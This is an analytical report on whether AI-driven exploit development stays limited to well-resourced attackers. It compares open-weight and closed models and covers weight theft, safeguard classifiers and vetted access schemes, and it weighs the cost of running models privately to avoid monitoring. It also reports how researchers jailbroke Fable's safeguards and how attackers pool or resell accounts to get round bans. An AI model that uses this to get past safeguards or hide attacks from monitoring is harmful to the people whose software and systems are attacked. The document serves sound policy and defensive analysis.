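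A model's results on AISI's ranges can differ widely from its skill at writing exploits. Two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen on its ranges, but on ExploitBench, Mythos Preview often reached arbitrary code execution and GPT-5.5 almost never did. Mythos 5 failed every attempt at the Zero Energy range, yet it did slightly better on ExploitBench than Mythos Preview, which had written zero-day exploits in April. Failure on Zero Energy therefore does not prove that K3.1 Pro cannot write zero-day exploits.

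AISI did not test exploit development in December, so the best evidence is Moonshot's own test, on which K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model is given a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual defences switched on. It gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to run its own code. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports scores of 33.3% for K3 and 85.7% for DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open model.

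The test seems to have had only 21 tasks. These scores all match whole numbers of tasks out of 21, as does the 90.5% for a version of K3.1 Pro trained with the cyber data that Moonshot removed. K3.1 Pro would have solved 17 tasks, K3 seven, V4.1-Flash 18 and the unfiltered version 19. If so, removing the data lowered the model's score by only two tasks, which could easily be due to chance. The ten-task improvement over K3 is too large to explain that way. With 21 tasks, K3.1 Pro's true success rate on such flaws is probably between 60% and 92%, and K3's between 17% and 55%.

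The score comes from Moonshot itself, but the company had little reason to exaggerate it, because it was announcing that it had limited the model's hacking ability and a lower score would have better supported that claim. The score is therefore fairly strong evidence that anyone can now download a model that writes working exploits for N-days, even with defences on. Premise 4 is false for an attacker who wants only N-day exploits.

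These results leave a gap in the evidence on zero-days, because the hint and the disclosed flaw meant the model didn't have to find the flaw itself. The gap may be small, since models older than Mythos Preview could often find flaws in well-defended software but mostly failed to exploit them, and exploitation is what the Moonshot test measures. An attacker could also use one model to find a flaw and another to write the exploit. K3.1 Pro can probably make zero-day exploits for some software, especially software with weaker defences than a browser. However, its published results do not show it both finding and exploiting a flaw in a target like Chrome, and K3's failure on all 41 Chrome flaws a few months earlier is a reason for caution.

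### Whether the tests understate open-weight models

Testers may get less out of an open-weight model than a determined attacker would. AISI acknowledged in July that its set-up probably made the open-weight models look slightly weaker than they are, because it had not adapted its tools or instructions to them. A token limit could also hold back a model that reasons at length. When AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens on its short tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models as before, but AISI did not run this check on the ranges.

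Risky Biz's *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that vulnerability researchers are getting better at finding bugs with open-weight models that are weaker than the leading closed ones. If a skilled person can make up for a model's weaknesses, testing the model alone underestimates what the two can do together. An unskilled attacker would not be able to make up for those weaknesses.

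The comparison also overstates how useful closed models are to an attacker. AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their safeguards off, but the public gets them with the safeguards on. An attacker might have done better with K3 than with a closed model that blocks requests for exploits, even though K3 scored far lower in the tests.

A test measures the model as released, but other people can keep improving it. Moonshot more than doubled K3's score on the company's exploit test by training the model further. A gang would not have Moonshot's resources, but the July result was a poor guide to what a well-funded organisation could make from K3's weights by the autumn.

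These objections mostly concern the size of the lag, and none shows that an open-weight model has matched the best closed models. Irregular ran K3 on its own equipment over long sessions and still found the closed models clearly ahead on the hardest work. It thought K3 had enough security knowledge but was less reliable at completing complicated attacks.

### What may be openly available in 2027

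According to Martin, AISI cites an NCSC assessment that the abilities of today's best closed models are likely to become available in open-weight models in 2027. In British intelligence assessments, "likely" usually means a probability of about 55% to 75%.

The measured lag gives similar dates. GPT-6 Astra, which found and exploited zero-days in Chrome's JavaScript engine, dates from September 2026. A lag of four to seven months would put an open-weight equivalent between January and April 2027. Counting from December instead gives April to July. If such a model appears, premise 4 will fail even for attacks on some of the best-defended software, unless the new model matches Astra on ranges but not on exploits.

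The forecast depends on companies continuing to publish their strongest models, and they may not. Maier reports that Moonshot does not want open weights to extend what AI can do in cyber attacks. The company says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. If every developer released weights only on that condition, the lag could stay at about three months indefinitely but could not fall much lower. One developer's restraint achieves little if a competitor publishes an equally capable model. By Moonshot's own count, V4.1-Flash already did slightly better than K3.1 Pro on the exploit test.

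Moonshot also argues that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. This is true, particularly for organisations that cannot access a restricted model. But the defender has to find the flaw, fix it and persuade everyone to update, while an attacker with the same model needs only one unpatched machine.

A delay of a few months protects better against zero-days than against N-days. While only closed models have an ability, software makers with access to them can find and fix flaws, so an attacker who later downloads an equally good model has to search code that a similar model has already searched. This should make new flaws harder to find in well-maintained software. But each fix also creates an N-day, the kind of flaw K3.1 Pro has been shown to exploit. The delay therefore protects organisations that install updates quickly, but it may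 leave slower ones worse off, because they will have more known flaws unpatched when anyone can download a capable model.

### Stolen weights

An attacker who wants a closed model without its safeguards could try to steal the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, is the best-known analysis of who might succeed. It defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should probably stop.

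| Level | Attacker | Approximate scale of the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
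| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Stealing a model's weights would be much cheaper than training a model, for anyone able to do it. A $10 million operation would cost about 2% of the estimated cost of training Grok 4. Premise 4 is therefore false for a state that can steal a model instead of training one. This does not weaken the argument's conclusion, because the argument already expects well-resourced actors such as these states to be a threat.

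A criminal gang with stolen weights would be a more serious counterexample, and SL3 is the security level meant to stop such gangs from stealing them. According to De Gregorio, the third draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to SL3 in its security measures. Anthropic announced stronger protection for its weights when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The measures were meant to stop organised criminals and most other non-state attackers, but Anthropic did not claim they would stop a state that specifically targeted the company.

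RAND's budgets date from 2024, before models could do much of an attacker's work. A gang with a capable model might now attempt an attack that used to take a larger team. K3.1 Pro is probably not good enough for this by itself, since it could not break into the range that had no known weaknesses. The GPT-6 Astra models could break into that range, but OpenAI controls who uses them.

Weights are also easy to pass on. In early 2023 Meta shared its model LLaMA with approved researchers, and within about a week copies were circulating publicly. The chief executive of the French developer Mistral confirmed that someone at one of its customers had leaked a Mistral model in January 2024. Neither leak required a sophisticated break-in, and both made the models available to people who could never have stolen them. A leak of a model like GPT-6 Astra would end the developer's control as completely as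 deliberate publication. A state that stole such a model for spying would have good reason to keep it secret, but a criminal might sell it.

If an equivalent open-weight model is released four to seven months later, stolen weights give the thief only that much of a head start, minus the time the theft took. A few months of exclusive access to new exploits may be worth $10 million to an intelligence agency, but most criminals would do better to wait for the open-weight model.

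## Where the model runs and who can detect it

Premise 5 is that running a capable model undetected takes large resources. For most software, the victim can't detect the search for a flaw, because the attacker tests a private copy. The company that makes PhotoBox, the invented picture app, sees one more download and learns of the search only when someone reports the flaw or uses the exploit. The makers of Chrome, Windows and Linux are in the same position, because anyone can install their products.

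An attacker usually has no copy of software that runs only on its owner's servers, such as a bank's website. Each test is therefore a request to the bank, which can record it and block the sender.

When attackers search for flaws in their own copy of the target software, the only outsiders likely to notice are those who supply the model or the hardware. A developer that runs the model as a service can see the requests and the account that sent them. A company that rents out chips can usually see who is paying and how much computing they use, but not what they use it for. If the attackers own the chips and have the model's weights, no supplier can see the work.

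### Who may use the strongest closed models

Anthropic first responded to the danger of Mythos Preview by limiting who could use it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it to find flaws in their own products and in open-source software. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that Anthropic admitted 150 more organisations in June, some of them in power, water and healthcare.

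Premise 4 was close to true for this model because it had about 200 users, all known organisations. An outsider would have needed to break into a partner's account or recruit someone who worked there.

Anthropic widened access on 9 June, when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners. *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) reports that the two share one underlying model. Since then, anyone with a paid account has been able to send requests to a model that can write exploits, so preventing misuse has depended on the safeguards around the model instead of on limiting access to selected users.

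In October, Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into a larger scheme with three levels of access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms:

| Level | Who can apply | Typical work | User limit | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | None by default | Two days |
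| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids | 25 | None |

An individual has to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A small security-testing firm with no public accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent report or client reference. The US government helps review applications for the highest level. Anthropic normally keeps participants' data to look for misuse, and it can withdraw access at any time.

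OpenAI's scheme, Daybreak, has two levels. The lower level, Blue, is open to individuals, while the higher level, Red, is for approved businesses, with few exceptions. Only Red relaxes the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, and the specialised GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) says that OpenAI verifies identity, monitors use and requires legal promises, and that individual members have had to log in with a physical security key since September. OpenAI forbids members to resell or pass on their access, and says a purchase or contract alone can't guarantee admission.

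That last condition matters for the argument from cost because it makes access depend on trust rather than money. An independent researcher with little money can get some of this access, while a gang with $50 million should get none. Premise 4 may therefore be true of the strongest closed models without supporting the conclusion that only *well-resourced* actors can use them.

Vetting can fail because a developer can't confirm what each person at a security firm will do with an exploit, even after checking that the firm exists and its staff are qualified. The user limits and retained data make it easier to trace misuse afterwards. Developers can also block a whole type of work for everyone. Martin reports that Anthropic said on 8 December that it would block all customers from using Claude to break encryption.

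### Telling a defender from an attacker

If PhotoBox's own engineer asks a model to find the caption flaw and prove that it is dangerous, the request may be word for word the same as an attacker's. Both want a picture that takes control of the app. They differ in what they do with the picture after the model has answered.

Anthropic deals with this by blocking more than it needs to. Every request to Fable passes through *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and answers. If a classifier flags a request to build an exploit or malware, the older Claude Opus 4.8 normally answers in Fable's place, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the check also covers files, web pages and anything else the model reads, so a user can trigger it without typing anything suspicious.

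The diversion hinders the hardest part of the job, completing an exploit, more than the rest. In the Windows tests by Xiao and colleagues, Opus 4.8 came close to a full exploit but never completed one, while Mythos Preview completed eight. Opus also has its own safeguards.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a trick that gets slightly past the filter still doesn't reach anything dangerous. Soon after the launch, even the question "What is protein?" switched users from Fable to the weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

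Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* cites Anthropic's figure that the model switches in under 5% of sessions. Suppose the true figure is 5%, one session in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and the filters catch every attacker. Only one in 500 switched sessions would involve an attack. A developer that closed every account with a switched session would ban 499 innocent customers for each attacker, so it needs more evidence than a single switch.

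Patterns in an account's activity over time provide some of that evidence. Forrester reports that Anthropic keeps all Fable and Mythos traffic for 30 days, so the company can review weeks of an account's use. Searches for zero-days tend to be large. The OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs, and XBOW's agents cost about $40,000 over six days. But a company checking its own code before a release would also run a thousand agents, so the developer can use volume to decide which accounts to examine but can infer little from it about a user's purpose.

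OpenAI tested its safeguards by giving its models requests for advanced work such as building exploit chains and getting past login checks. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with the standard safeguards. With Daybreak Blue, which removes the filters outside the model, it completed only 2.0%, because the model itself had learned to refuse. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained for approved security work, completed 95.0%.

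The 1.5% is impressive as a measure of refusals, but it doesn't measure what a skilled person can achieve with GPT-5.6 Sol, which XBOW used to build its Chrome exploit chain. OpenAI's test counts replies to requests for plainly dangerous work, but much of the work of building an exploit is reading code and working out why a program crashed, and programmers routinely ask for help with both.

Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully proof against *jailbreaks*, prompts that get around safeguards. When it restored Fable in July, nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a whole class of harmful work, but people had found narrower ones. A narrow jailbreak is less useful for hunting zero-days than for asking a single question, because it has to keep working throughout a long project while the developer collects evidence of it.

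### Bans and resold access

Closing an account stops an attacker only until they get another. In May 2026 Google reported that groups linked to China were automating the creation of premium accounts and pooling accounts with several American AI developers, so losing one account did little to interrupt their work. Google suggests that developers look for network traffic associated with services that combine many accounts.

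These groups presumably had government funding, yet they used commercial models that their rivals run. They could have hidden their activity more easily by running open-weight models on their own machines. They seem to have judged that the better models were worth the risk of being seen, at least for everyday tasks such as research and fixing code.

Other people sell pooled access as a business, including the resellers in the NCSC warning that Martin reported. The identity-management company Okta describes one reseller that can charge 5% to 15% of the official price, partly because it exploits the free credit that comes with new accounts. At those rates, work that officially costs $40,000 would cost $2,000 to $6,000. The models on offer were Opus 4.8 and older ones, not Fable or Mythos.

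*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared 17 unofficial services that sell model access with the official ones. It found unreliable results and cases where the seller had substituted a different model for the one it advertised. The best model may succeed at writing exploits while the second-best almost never does, so an undisclosed substitution could make the purchase worthless.

Resale hides the buyer's name from the developer, but if the seller really delivers Claude, the request still reaches Anthropic's computers and passes through the usual safeguards. The seller can also read the request, and ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* notes that resellers may sell their customers' prompts as training data for other models. It also reports that Anthropic has begun to ask some new users for government ID, which makes large pools of accounts harder to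 build.

Reports of bans and misuse come from the developers, and each developer can see only how its own models are used. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that more sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models or other providers, so Anthropic's reports probably understate what the most capable attackers do. If Anthropic detects less misuse, attackers could have given up or switched to other models.

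Premise 5 is therefore at least partly right for closed services. It is difficult to run a long search on a strong, monitored model without being noticed, and the safeguards obstruct the search even when nobody identifies who is running it. Money helps an attacker buy more accounts and make more attempts, but the attacker still lacks the developer's permission.

### Rented chips

Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it on chips rented from a cloud provider. The provider knows the name on the account, the payment method, and which chips the customer uses and for how long. It can also measure how much data goes in and out, but it usually doesn't read the customer's requests to the model, because customers run their own software and many are companies with confidential data.

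An exploit search looks much like ordinary business in those records, because a software firm using an open-weight model to review its code rents the same chips and keeps them busy in the same way. Training a model is far more conspicuous. A finished model can run on as few as eight chips, but Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 would occupy about 100,000 chips for 100 days.

A provider's records are therefore more useful after an attack than before it. If investigators trace an attack to a rented machine, they can ask the provider who paid for it. How much they learn depends on how carefully the provider checked the customer's identity.

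American law requires cloud providers to do less checking of their customers than banks must do. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who were training large models that could be useful in cyber attacks. The proposal was based on two presidential orders, and it had not taken effect when President Trump revoked one of them in January 2025.

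Another approach would treat renting as an export. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department has long held that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The department said so in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. The Remote Access Security Act would let the department regulate remote access to controlled items, but as of June 2026 Congress had not passed it.

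Even the 2024 proposal would have done little about the attacker considered here. It required reports on training, and this attacker only runs a model that someone else trained. The identity check covered foreigners, so it would have missed an American criminal. Verifying names would still deter some people and help the police find others, but the provider would not learn from a name that a customer was looking for flaws in Chrome.

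Many people who use open-weight models pay a company by the token to run the model for them, instead of renting chips themselves. Moonshot offers this service for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Such a company can use the same safeguards as the developer of a closed model, but it can also choose not to, and customers can move to another host of the same model. A Mythos 5 customer who switches cloud companies still gets Anthropic's model.

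### Owned hardware

An attacker who buys the chips can be detected only through the purchase, any export licence and the electricity use. The seller knows where it delivered the equipment. Governments that restrict exports of advanced chips, as the United States does for China, can ask who the final user will be and refuse a licence. These measures work best against large orders, because a country that wants to train leading models needs tens of thousands of chips.

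A server with eight of the latest chips draws about 14 kilowatts, roughly as much as two home chargers for electric cars. The 100,000 chips in the Grok 4 example would draw more than 100 megawatts, as much as a small city. An electricity company or someone studying satellite images would almost certainly notice a site that big, but neither would notice a single server in an office building.

A state has little reason to worry about any of these signals. Its own agencies issue the licences, run or regulate the electricity grid, and direct the police who would investigate. It can put the model in a military data centre and classify the project. It still has to hide from foreign intelligence services, but it already does that for its other hacking. Premise 5 therefore adds almost nothing to a state's costs. A gang whose government tolerates it gets some of the same protection for free.

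The premise has to do its work on everyone else, and there the size of the bill matters.

### What it costs to host a large open-weight model

Kimi K3.1 Pro has three trillion parameters. A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the fast memory attached to the chips. If each parameter takes 4 bits, or half a byte, the weights need

3,000,000,000,000 × 0.5 bytes = 1.5 terabytes

The model also needs memory for the text each agent is reading and writing. Adding a third of the weights' size for this brings the total to 2 terabytes. A model with a tenth as many parameters needs 150 gigabytes for its weights and 200 gigabytes in all.

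Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip still in wide use, has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, and the newer B300 has 288. Two terabytes would fill 25 H100s or seven B300s, but these chips normally come in servers of eight, so in practice an operator would need 32 H100s or eight B300s. The smaller model would fit on four H100s or one B300.

The table uses rental prices of $2 an hour for an H100, the rate behind the Grok 4 estimate, and $6 an hour for a B300. It counts a month as 730 hours. The purchase prices are $30,000 for an H100 and $60,000 for a B300, including a share of the server. All four prices are round assumptions, and real prices vary with the seller and the market.

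| Model size | Chips | Monthly rent | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 trillion parameters | 32 H100s | $46,700 | $960,000 |
| 3 trillion parameters | 8 B300s | $35,000 | $480,000 |
| 300 billion parameters | 4 H100s | $5,800 | $120,000 |
| 300 billion parameters | 1 B300 | $4,400 | $60,000 |

Buying the eight B300s costs as much as renting them for about 14 months. Electricity adds little, about $1,500 a month for 14 kilowatts at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

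These costs cover only enough hardware to load the model, and running many agents at once takes more memory. A server with eight B300s has about 0.8 terabytes left after loading the larger model, and all the agents running at the same time have to share it. An attacker who wanted hundreds of agents might need five such servers, at $175,000 a month. Storing each parameter in 8 bits, which usually preserves more of a model's quality, would double the memory needed to load the model and require two servers instead of one.

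RAND's 2024 report on stolen model weights assumes that a criminal syndicate can spend up to $1 million on one operation and a lone professional hacker up to $10,000. These are rough planning assumptions rather than the budgets of real gangs, and successful ransomware groups may have much more.

The syndicate could buy an eight-chip B300 server for about half its $1 million budget, or rent one for six months for $210,000. Even if every price in the table doubled, renting would still cost less than half the budget. The lone professional could not buy the server, but could rent it for almost nine days with $10,000, which is longer than XBOW's six-day sprint. The same money would rent a single B300 to run the smaller model for more than two months. An amateur with $1,000 could rent the server for about 21 hours.

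Premise 5 is therefore false for an organised gang if K3.1 Pro is good enough for its purposes. The gang can buy a private machine for roughly what one top security researcher earns in a year, and no developer or cloud provider will see what the gang does on it. The premise is partly true for a person acting alone, who can afford to rent chips but will leave a record with the provider. Buying enough chips to run the larger model is too expensive for one person.

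The value of the cheaper hardware depends on how good smaller models become. Size alone is a poor guide to ability, since K3.1 Pro is no larger than K3 but did more than twice as well on Moonshot's exploit test. If further training can improve a 300-billion-parameter model by as much, the cost of running a capable model privately could fall to a few thousand dollars a month.

Using K3.1 Pro through Moonshot is cheaper for small jobs than buying hardware, so most attackers would buy their own only to keep their requests private. Franzen gives the model's prices as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. AISI puts a successful attack on a simulated network at about $42. At that rate, $35,000 would pay for more than 800 attacks, so someone who wants only a few exploits would be spending most of that money on privacy.

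In December 2026 the models with the strongest record of making zero-day exploits, such as GPT-6 Astra, were all on monitored services. An attacker who wants to avoid monitoring therefore has to use a weaker model, unless they have stolen the weights of a stronger one.

### The American order of June 2026

Governments can also control who uses a model. The United States tried this on 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. According to Mayer Brown, the order applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

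Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the rule for Mythos 5. On 30 June the government lifted the controls, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick confirmed the change and said officials had spent two weeks working with the company. Mythos 5 returned first to a set of American organisations while Anthropic negotiated access for its other partners.

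The cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code.

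Anthropic had an interest in that result because it wanted its product back, but it named the models, and others can test most of them. If the result is right, the order took Fable away from hundreds of organisations and an unknown number of ordinary customers because of something anyone could already do with a free download. The government may still have had reason to worry, because it had learned that one safeguard could fail and could not know on 12 June whether the next failure would expose abilities that Kimi K2.7 lacked.

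Anthropic responded by training a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were very strong. The new classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

The order rested on a new reading of the law. Mayer Brown says the department had never before treated access to a model as an export. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to have the order struck down. Nationality is also a poor way to identify attackers, since the rule keeps a Canadian hospital from using the model to check its own systems without stopping an American criminal from using it.

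Still, the episode shows that a government could make one of the world's strongest models unavailable for 18 days with a single letter, but a letter to Moonshot could not do the same to copies of Kimi K2.7 on other people's machines.

### China's draft export controls

Chinese developers publish the leading open-weight models, so China's rules could matter more for premise 4 than America's. On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of controlled exports. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 23 of them concern AI, and that the draft would prohibit the export of 14 of the 40 and restrict the other 26.

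According to AsiaOne, the draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and alter malware, and it would restrict AI tools for discovering vulnerabilities. The Chinese authorities cited the danger to critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems.

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says the draft export rules have wide exceptions. They don't cover access through apps, websites and programming interfaces, so foreigners could keep using Chinese models as a service. They also exclude technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The government invited comments until 15 November, but exporters had to start registering some transfers immediately.

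A week after the draft appeared, Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro and said it would publish the weights by 4 November, in the middle of the consultation. The new controls would not apply to that model because they exempt public technology. They might delay or stop a later model, but only if officials decide that a general model counts as a tool for finding vulnerabilities. That decision will be hard if skill at writing exploits comes mostly from skill at programming, because a rule broad enough to cover the next Kimi model could also cover every good coding model that China sells abroad.

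Reuters reported in July that Chinese officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about going further and limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If China did this and American developers kept their best weights private, open-weight models would probably fall further behind the best closed ones, and premise 4 would become more accurate for attackers outside China. Export controls would not stop criminals in China from using Chinese models, or stop anyone who has already saved a copy of K3.1 Pro from using it.

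## Attacks seen so far, and what an attack needs besides an exploit

In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes criminals made with AI. Most attacks linked to AI since then have used already known weaknesses. The table lists the best-documented cases by the month they were reported.

| Case | Attacker | Target | Type of flaw | AI's part | Evidence of AI's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
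| Login bypass (May) | Criminals working together | Users of a web administration tool | Zero-day | Probably helped find and exploit the flaw | Fairly strong |
| DIVD (October) | Not named | A Dutch security institute | Two zero-days | Carried out the break-in | Limited |
| PHP (October) | Not named | Websites | Zero-day, then N-day | Found the flaw, and probably wrote most of the exploits | Moderate |
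| PaperCut (November) | Not named | Hundreds of organisations | N-day | Probably wrote the exploits | Moderate |
| exploit_agent (November) | Russian-speaking hackers | French websites | N-day | Wrote and ran the exploits | Strong |

### A criminal zero-day

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how several prominent criminals worked together to plan an attack on many organisations at once. One of their exploits was a script that bypasses two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web browser. Two-factor authentication is a second check, often a code sent to a phone, that a website may require after a password.

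The flaw was a mistake in logic. The tool's programmer had built in an exception that trusted something the tool should have checked. Software that searches for crashes misses such mistakes. Google thinks the leading models are good at finding these flaws because they can infer what the programmer intended and identify where the code does something else.

Google has "high confidence" that a model helped the criminals find and exploit the flaw, though it doesn't believe they used its own model, Gemini. The script contained textbook-style explanations, detailed help menus and a severity score that a model had apparently made up. These clues are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the code.

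The criminals may never have used the exploit. Google thinks it may have stopped them by discovering the flaw first, and SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals' own errors probably hindered them. They would also have needed a valid username and password for each victim. The case suggests that criminals can use AI to make a zero-day for software that lacks a browser's defences. We don't know how much they spent, and as a group of prominent criminals, they may have had plenty of money.

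Government-backed groups have shown interest too. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, the North Korean group APT45 sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. This gave it more exploits than it could practically have managed without AI. Other groups tried giving a model a collection of more than 85,000 real flaws reported to a Chinese platform between 2010 and 2016, so that it would read code more like an expert. This is evidence of research, but it doesn't show that any of these groups used an AI-made zero-day in an attack.

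### Exploits made from patches

Google's strongest evidence of AI-made exploits in real attacks concerns N-days. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes a system that Google named exploit_agent. It compares the code of popular web applications before and after each patch, infers what the patch fixed, drafts an exploit and runs it automatically. It uses both leading commercial models and models on privately run machines. An attacker can therefore combine the two kinds of access, which the argument from cost treats separately.

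Google found the system on a server that its operators had left exposed to the internet. The server also held data stolen from victims, mostly French media, entertainment and education websites. Other files included scripts for guessing passwords and installing *webshells*, small programs that let an attacker control a web server remotely. One script removed webshells that rival attackers had installed. This is much firmer evidence than the style of a script, because investigators found the working system and the stolen data together.

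In *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, Otto (2026) writes that no human took part at any stage of the intrusion. Google's quoted claim covers only the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities, so people may still have chosen the targets or decided what to do with the data. Google linked the system to Russian speakers because of comments in its code, but it did not name a group or a state, so nobody outside the operation knows how much money was behind it. Google describes the barrier to using such systems as low, however.

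Google also suggests that attackers might prefer N-days even if they could afford to look for zero-days, because a patch leaves little code to search, while a zero-day could be anywhere in the program.

Attacks on PaperCut's printer-management software show how quickly attackers can exploit flaws once they become public. In late August attackers combined two flaws in the software and used them as zero-days. Riley links AI only to what happened after the flaws were disclosed. Within a day of disclosure, security researchers and the security company Huntress had used models to write working exploits. Four days after disclosure, the monitoring company GreyNoise was tracking a campaign that went on to hit hundreds of organisations, probably with exploits that models had written. In one network, the attackers took only minutes to gain the administrator account that controls all the others. An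 organisation that installs updates once a week could easily have installed the fix too late.

### PHP and DIVD

PHP is a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, so a flaw in it can expose many servers. *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster* (Booth, 2026) reports that AI found a major flaw in PHP in October, and that details leaked while researchers were racing to fix it. Attempts to exploit PHP surged. Anyone who read the leaked details before the fix arrived could have used them to build a zero-day exploit without paying to find the flaw.

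Otto reports that hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of the 21 October patches for two PHP flaws. Most didn't work, and AI had probably written them. Drafting something that looks like an exploit now costs almost nothing, but a beginner may not know how to test it. The failures are only partly reassuring, because exploits are easy to copy. If 300 people publish exploits and only 1% work, everyone else can use the three that do.

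Paganini (2026) reports in *AI Agent Chains Zammad Zero-Days To Take Over DIVD Systems in Seconds* that an AI agent broke into the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a volunteer organisation that warns others about flaws in their systems. The agent used two zero-days in Zammad, a program for handling support requests. It gained full control within seconds, stole data and moved on to other services. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, has since added Zammad flaws to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used.

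The evidence that the attackers used zero-days is stronger than the evidence of what AI contributed. A person typing commands couldn't take over a machine in seconds, but an ordinary script could if both exploits were prepared in advance. An agent would be the better explanation if the software chose its own route to the other services. Even then, a person could have found both flaws, written the exploits and given them to the agent. So this case suggests that attackers have used an agent to carry out an attack with zero-days, but it doesn't show whether AI made the exploits.

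### Faster and cheaper, but not new

In November, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks. The title of the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) suggests that these attacks also mostly exploited known weaknesses.

According to Martin, organisations in several sectors had reported attacks with *agentic offensive frameworks*, programs that guide AI agents through an attack. Security testers originally built these programs for authorised tests. The most prominent, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-backed groups use Artex.

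The NCSC considers these frameworks faster and more thorough than people working without them. They learn from failures immediately and are cheap to run in large numbers. But they rely on weaknesses that organisations could have fixed, such as a forgotten key or an unprotected interface between programs. An agent can now find such weaknesses in minutes. The NCSC says ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

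Zero-day attacks also seem to have become more common. Otto reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. If the rate were still 11 and the cases were independent, only about 0.2% of months would have 22 or more. The cases aren't fully independent, because one attack may use several flaws, as the PaperCut attack did. August may also have attracted attention because it was unusually bad. The increase is probably real, but the count doesn't separate AI-made exploits from human-made ones.

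Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded in September that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. British officials were more cautious in early November. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers were fixing far more flaws, including over a thousand in the Linux kernel in one month, but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Both accounts can be true, because even 22 exploited zero-days a month is tiny compared with the thousands of flaws that software makers are fixing. Many of those flaws are of no use to an attacker, software makers may have fixed others before anyone could exploit them, and attackers may also lack something besides exploits.

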